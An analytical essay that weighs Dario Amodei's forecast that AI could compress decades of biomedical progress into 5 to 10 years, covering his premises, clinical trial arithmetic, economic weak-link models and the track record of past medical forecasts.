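The tenfold figure starts from his estimate that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things, accounts for more than half of all progress in biology. His examples include CRISPR gene editing, mRNA vaccines and cheap DNA sequencing. He thinks powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. A very small number of scientists make them, and often the same people make several, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many were possible years before anyone made them, and most don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue many at once.

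Amodei doubts that AI could fit 100 years of progress into one year, but he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. Both would require progress at least 100 times faster than normal. The difference is that some experiments have to run in sequence, and a single year allows very few rounds, no matter how many projects run in parallel.

Some readers find Amodei too cautious. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objects that he gives no reason why AI should stay only slightly smarter than the best humans for 5 to 10 years. Amodei expects AI to help build better AI, but he thinks each gain in intelligence will matter less once other things limit research.

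His argument depends on five premises:

- AI reaches expert level in the thinking parts of research.
- It runs in many fast copies.
- More and better thinking makes experiments more productive and leads to new methods.
- Laboratories and clinical trials expand to match.
- Regulators, funders and hospitals adapt.

### Expert-level thinking

Amodei assumes this premise and asks what would follow from it. The best support for it is how quickly models have improved. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored twice as high as expert virologists on practical questions, and by May 2026 METR's time horizon had reached at least 16 hours. However, METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, and 16 hours is well short of the weeks of independent work in Amodei's definition.

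Agrawal and colleagues expect science to keep needing human judgement, which they define as the ability to assess what actual and possible situations mean and how much they matter. Judgement includes guessing at plausible causes, drawing analogies and weighing conflicting aims. They expect it to remain hard for AI for about ten years, especially where data are sparse, though they accept that AI may eventually acquire it. The expectation that judgement will remain hard for AI is an assumption of their model, not a finding.

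Even if they are right, a tenfold rate is still possible, but only if people do no more than 10 per cent of the original work on each project. If people have to do a share j of that work, the same staff can complete up to 1/j times as many projects. In the earlier example of a laboratory using a system like Robin, people still did 190 of 872 hours, or 22 per cent, so the same staff could complete at most 4.6 times as many projects.

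### Many fast copies

The chips a company uses to train a model can afterwards run many copies of it. In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei asks readers to imagine 50 million geniuses appearing in about 2027. Even a million copies working at ten times human speed would do as much thinking as ten million people, slightly more than the roughly nine million researchers UNESCO counted worldwide in 2018.

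Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so a million of them would be less useful than a million independent scientists. Amodei suggests that developers could train groups of copies for different kinds of work, but it is unclear how much more varied this would make their ideas.

Matching the next 50 years of human progress in 5 would take more than ten times today's effort, because the number of human researchers would grow over those 50 years. If research effort grew by 3 per cent a year, 50 years would contain as much work as 113 years at today's level. Fitting that into 5 years would take about 23 times today's effort. At 6 per cent a year, the growth that Bloom and colleagues found in drug research, it would take 58 times. Both figures assume that progress depends only on the total amount of work. Copies of an AI could probably do that much thinking, but laboratories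 could not easily run 23 times as many experiments, so AI would have to learn more from each one.

### Better experiments and new methods

Some historical evidence supports the idea that one new method can produce decades' worth of progress. According to OpenAI, which stands to gain from optimism about AI in medicine, nearly two-thirds of the antibiotic classes still in use date from the 1940s to the 1960s. Researchers in that period had learned to search soil microbes for substances that kill bacteria. Discovery slowed once they had found the ones that were easy to find, so a similar burst of progress may not last unless further methods follow.

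Amodei's main example of a late discovery is CRISPR. Scientists knew about the repeated DNA sequences in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn them into a tool for gene editing. Much of that delay was spent waiting for data and experiments, so a cleverer scientist could not have skipped all of it. In 2005, three groups reported that the DNA between the repeats matched viruses. They could see the match only because laboratories had by then sequenced enough genomes. Experiments in 2007 confirmed that CRISPR was a defence system, researchers identified a missing component in 2011, and the programmable version followed a year later.

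Amodei could reply that a better scientist would have asked for the missing data sooner. But the need for that data is easier to see in hindsight. Many other oddities in bacterial DNA must have looked just as promising in 1990 and led nowhere, and nobody writes about them. Early success also brings scientists more money and better students, which could explain why the same people make several major discoveries.

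AlphaFold is the best evidence that AI can produce a new method, and Amodei calls it a proof of principle in a narrow area. It learned from roughly 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over five decades. No such dataset exists for most biological questions, so AI would first have to arrange for someone to build one.

The tenfold figure also requires the rest of biology to keep up with the major discoveries. If they account for half of progress and only they come ten times as fast, the overall rate rises to

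0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 times

If these discoveries account for 80 per cent of progress, the overall rate rises to 8.2 times. Amodei says most other progress follows from them, which would bring the rate closer to ten times. But that other progress can take years to follow, because researchers still have to turn a new tool into treatments and test them.

### Larger laboratories and faster trials

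Drug Target Review, a trade publication, calls claims of tenfold faster drug development misleading because they cover only the work before trials. Amodei expects trials to become faster too, so this criticism does not apply to him. He argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so companies need huge numbers of patients to detect a benefit.

The earlier formula for trial size supports him, since a drug with twice the effect needs a quarter of the patients. In the earlier example of a drug for lung scarring, the trial would need 25 patients per group instead of 100. At the recruitment rate planned for rentosertib's trial, enrollment would take about 4 months instead of 16. Including a year of treatment for the last patient, the trial would last 16 months instead of 28. A trial of 50 people could still miss a serious side effect that affects one patient in 100,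 so regulators would have to accept more uncertainty or follow patients after approval.

Amodei's best example is the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which by his count won approval in nine months. In Pfizer's trial of about 43,000 people, 162 people in the placebo group caught the disease, compared with 8 in the vaccine group. The effect was so large, and infection so common, that the trial produced a result within months. Governments also paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. A drug for a slow or rare disease might have a large effect, but it would have none of the other advantages.

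The number of trials would also have to grow. The FDA approves about 50 new drugs a year. If it approved 500 and success rates stayed the same, about 6,300 candidates would have to enter Phase I each year, and 950 would reach Phase III. At 1,000 patients per Phase III programme, those 950 candidates would require almost a million new volunteers a year. If the drugs had twice the effect, a quarter as many volunteers would be enough, and fewer candidates would probably fail. Better drugs would therefore relieve the shortage of volunteers much more than better recruitment would.

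### Institutions that adapt

Amodei thinks medicine has an advantage over nuclear power and supersonic flight, which worked technically but met resistance. Doctors and patients generally use effective new drugs once regulators approve them. He also suggests AI could help improve the trial system or set up places where trials involve less bureaucracy.

Past experience is less encouraging. Amlodipine took 17 years to get from Phase III trials into British health policy, and Scannell and colleagues found that regulators rarely relax their rules. A rapid increase in new drugs would also create more chances for the safety scandals that lead to stricter rules. But the RECOVERY trial showed that hospitals and regulators can reorganise within weeks when they see a strong reason to. A drug that cured most patients with a fatal disease might be reason enough, but a slightly better psoriasis pill would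 not.

### The premise that carries the most weight

The table follows one new treatment from idea to approval, starting from the earlier estimates of 5.5 years before trials and 10.5 years of trials and review. The split of the 5.5 years and the savings in the laboratory are invented.

| Improvement, each added to the ones above | Thinking | Laboratory and animal work | Trials and review | Total years | Speed-up |
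|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 4 | 10.5 | 16 | 1 |
| AI does the thinking almost instantly | 0 | 4 | 10.5 | 14.5 | 1.1 |
| Better experiments cut laboratory work to a quarter | 0 | 1 | 10.5 | 11.5 | 1.4 |
| Trials run without gaps or recruitment delays | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5.3 |
| Trials and review take one year, as Amodei thinks possible | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 |

Amodei's claim is about the rate of progress, but progress within a window of 5 to 10 years depends on how long each treatment takes to reach patients. If it takes 16 years, none of AI's new ideas will reach patients within the window. At three years per treatment, researchers could make up to three attempts in a decade, each informed by the last. Amodei thinks a few attempts will be necessary.

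The largest gain in the table comes from faster trials. By Amodei's reasoning, trials can become that much faster only if the drugs work much better, and that depends on AI producing better experiments and new methods. The same improvement would reduce the number of laboratories and volunteers required and give regulators a reason to change. Of the five premises, the argument depends most on this one, which has little direct evidence to support it. In tests on old CRISPR screens, most models made only slightly better choices after seeing experimental results, and AI-discovered drugs have not clearly done better than others in Phase II.

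### Economists who expect less

The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that, over ten years, AI would raise productivity across the economy by at most 0.55 per cent and GDP by at most 0.90 per cent. As Agrawal and colleagues point out, he left out AI's effects on science because he thought large changes there were unlikely within ten years. His estimate therefore does not measure how much a change in science would be worth. It also depends on disputed data about ordinary work. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel made different choices and estimated that AI would raise productivity growth by 0.7 percentage points a year, compared with less than 0.1 for Acemoglu.

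In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford University include research in their model of the economy, which they treat as a long list of tasks that all have to be done. Machines take over more tasks and keep improving at them, which also speeds up research and leads to further automation. The tasks left to people improve slowly and hold back the rest, like the weak links in a chain. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones gives an example from research in which a computer can do the mathematics very quickly, but people still have to decide which hypothesis to test.

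In the January 2026 version of Jones and Tonetti's model, output per person is 4 per cent higher after 20 years than if growth had stayed constant, and 19 per cent higher after 40 years. If growth would otherwise have been 2 per cent a year, it averages about 2.2 per cent over the first 20 years and 2.4 per cent over the full 40. In the March version, they lowered the 40-year gain to 13 per cent.

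### Automating a third of the economy

A simpler calculation shows why the gains are so small. Jones and Tonetti ask what would happen if AI did all cognitive work, about a third of the economy by cost, infinitely well. The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Let A be the output of the tasks that AI takes over and B the output of the rest. Total output Y follows from

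Y^(−k) = a·A^(−k) + b·B^(−k), where k = (1 − σ)/σ

and a and b are fixed weights. When σ is below 1, k is positive. As A grows without limit, A^(−k) shrinks to zero and only the second term remains. If the automated tasks used to account for a share s of costs, they also made up a share s of the right-hand side, so 1 − s of it is left. Solving for Y gives

new output / old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

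When σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1 and the gain is 1/(1 − s), the same ceiling as in Amdahl's law. Automating a third of the economy then multiplies output by 1/(2/3), or 1.5. The often-quoted 50 per cent limit on the increase in output therefore holds only if σ is 0.5 or lower.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Output after automating a third of the economy | Share of costs to automate for a tenfold gain |
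|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.19 times | 99.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 90% |
| 0.75 | 3.4 times | 54% |

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 in their main model and round the gain to 18 per cent. The calculation leaves everyone else's work unchanged. If the people AI replaced moved to the remaining tasks, output would rise further.

The long-run forecasts are also uncertain. To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half as high, the estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from at least 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. In another version of the forecast, machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Growth approaches 10 per cent a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential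 tasks always need people. That version is best read as an extreme case, because it starts with growth of 4.2 per cent in 2020, about twice the actual trend.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links. The timing of automation matters too. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, because it expects automation to come sooner than Jones does. Jones still calls AI probably the most transformative technology of the modern era, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026).

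### What the economic models imply for biomedicine

These models are a reason to expect a large gain only when AI has dealt with nearly all the slow stages of research. Jones and Tonetti found a similar pattern in American economic history. If businesses had stopped automating further tasks in 1950 and only improved the machines they already had, they would have lost about 87 per cent of their productivity growth up to 2023. A laboratory that keeps buying faster AI for reading and data analysis but changes nothing else would be in the same position.

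But the elasticity for biomedical research may be very different from that of the whole economy. It is low if no amount of computing can replace an experiment on mice. If a computer model or a test on human cells can replace most such experiments, the elasticity is high, and automating about half of the work could be enough for a tenfold gain. Amodei's premise about new methods is in effect a prediction that AI will raise this elasticity.

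Jones and Tonetti's model cannot show whether he is right, because it assumes that research uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy. Biomedicine may be easier to automate than the average industry, since much of it is desk work, or harder, since it also involves work with animals and patients. Biomedical progress could also be very fast without raising GDP much, because GDP includes sales of a cancer drug but not the extra years of life it gives patients. Benjamin Jones, the economist who wrote about the burden of knowledge, argues in *AI in Research & Development* that AI's effect on research could matter more than its effect on ordinary production.

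### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in industry, along with 60 "superforecasters" whose past forecasts were unusually accurate. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the forecasts fall far short of what the leaders of AI companies predict. The median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that by 2040 AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics. The experts disagreed widely, and this disagreement accounted for about half of the variation in the forecasts, with the experts' own uncertainty accounting for the other half.

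A mathematical milestone is evidence only about whether AI can do expert-level thinking, since a proof doesn't require experiments on animals or patients. Experts may have been too cautious even about that, as Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) reports that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The institute also had to revise its first report because it misframed a question about what the panel would later conclude, as readers discuss under its *Introducing LEAP*.

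Forecasting platforms ask narrower questions, which are easier to score. On Good Judgment Open, the drug company Roche asked how many of Insilico Medicine's AI-discovered drugs would enter Phase III by 30 September 2025. Insilico's lead candidate, rentosertib, missed that date by about a year.

Company leaders are more optimistic. Agrawal and colleagues quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said in 2025 that designing a drug takes ten years on average, and that AI might reduce this to months or even weeks. Ten years is close to the length of the whole process, including trials, but a few weeks could cover only the design. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that year that by 2035 anyone should be able to call on as much intellectual capacity as everyone in the world had in 2025. His forecast doesn't specify how much medicine would gain from this.

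All three leaders have a financial interest in such forecasts, because optimism helps their companies raise money. Agrawal and colleagues add that the leaders may sincerely believe forecasts that are too optimistic. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei writes that he had avoided discussing AI's benefits partly because doing so can sound like propaganda. However, company leaders see unreleased models before anyone else, which is a reason not to dismiss their forecasts about AI itself, but they have no comparable advantage in predicting clinical trials.

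### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts about new medical technology have often been too optimistic. When President Clinton announced the first draft of the human genome in 2000, he said it would revolutionise the treatment of most diseases. Genome data led to better cancer drugs and treatments for some rare diseases, but the number of new drugs per billion dollars kept falling for another decade. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years. Programs now match specialists at reading some kinds of scan, but hospitals still train radiologists. Isomorphic Labs also missed Hassabis's first target date for human trials.

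The COVID-19 vaccines are the main exception. In early 2020, Anthony Fauci, the American government's leading infectious-disease specialist, estimated that a vaccine would take 12 to 18 months, and some vaccine experts thought that far too optimistic. Regulators authorised the first vaccines within a year. These cases are famous, not a representative sample, but the failed forecasts were mostly about how soon a technical advance would change medical practice, not whether the advance would happen.

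It is too early to judge Amodei's forecast. He wrote in the essay that, on an aggressive timeline for AI, everything on his list could happen within 7 to 12 years, which means between 2031 and 2036. By then, national statistics would show whether cancer deaths had fallen by 95 per cent. A lifespan of 150 years would be much harder to confirm, as he acknowledges, because nobody who received the treatment would have had time to live that long.
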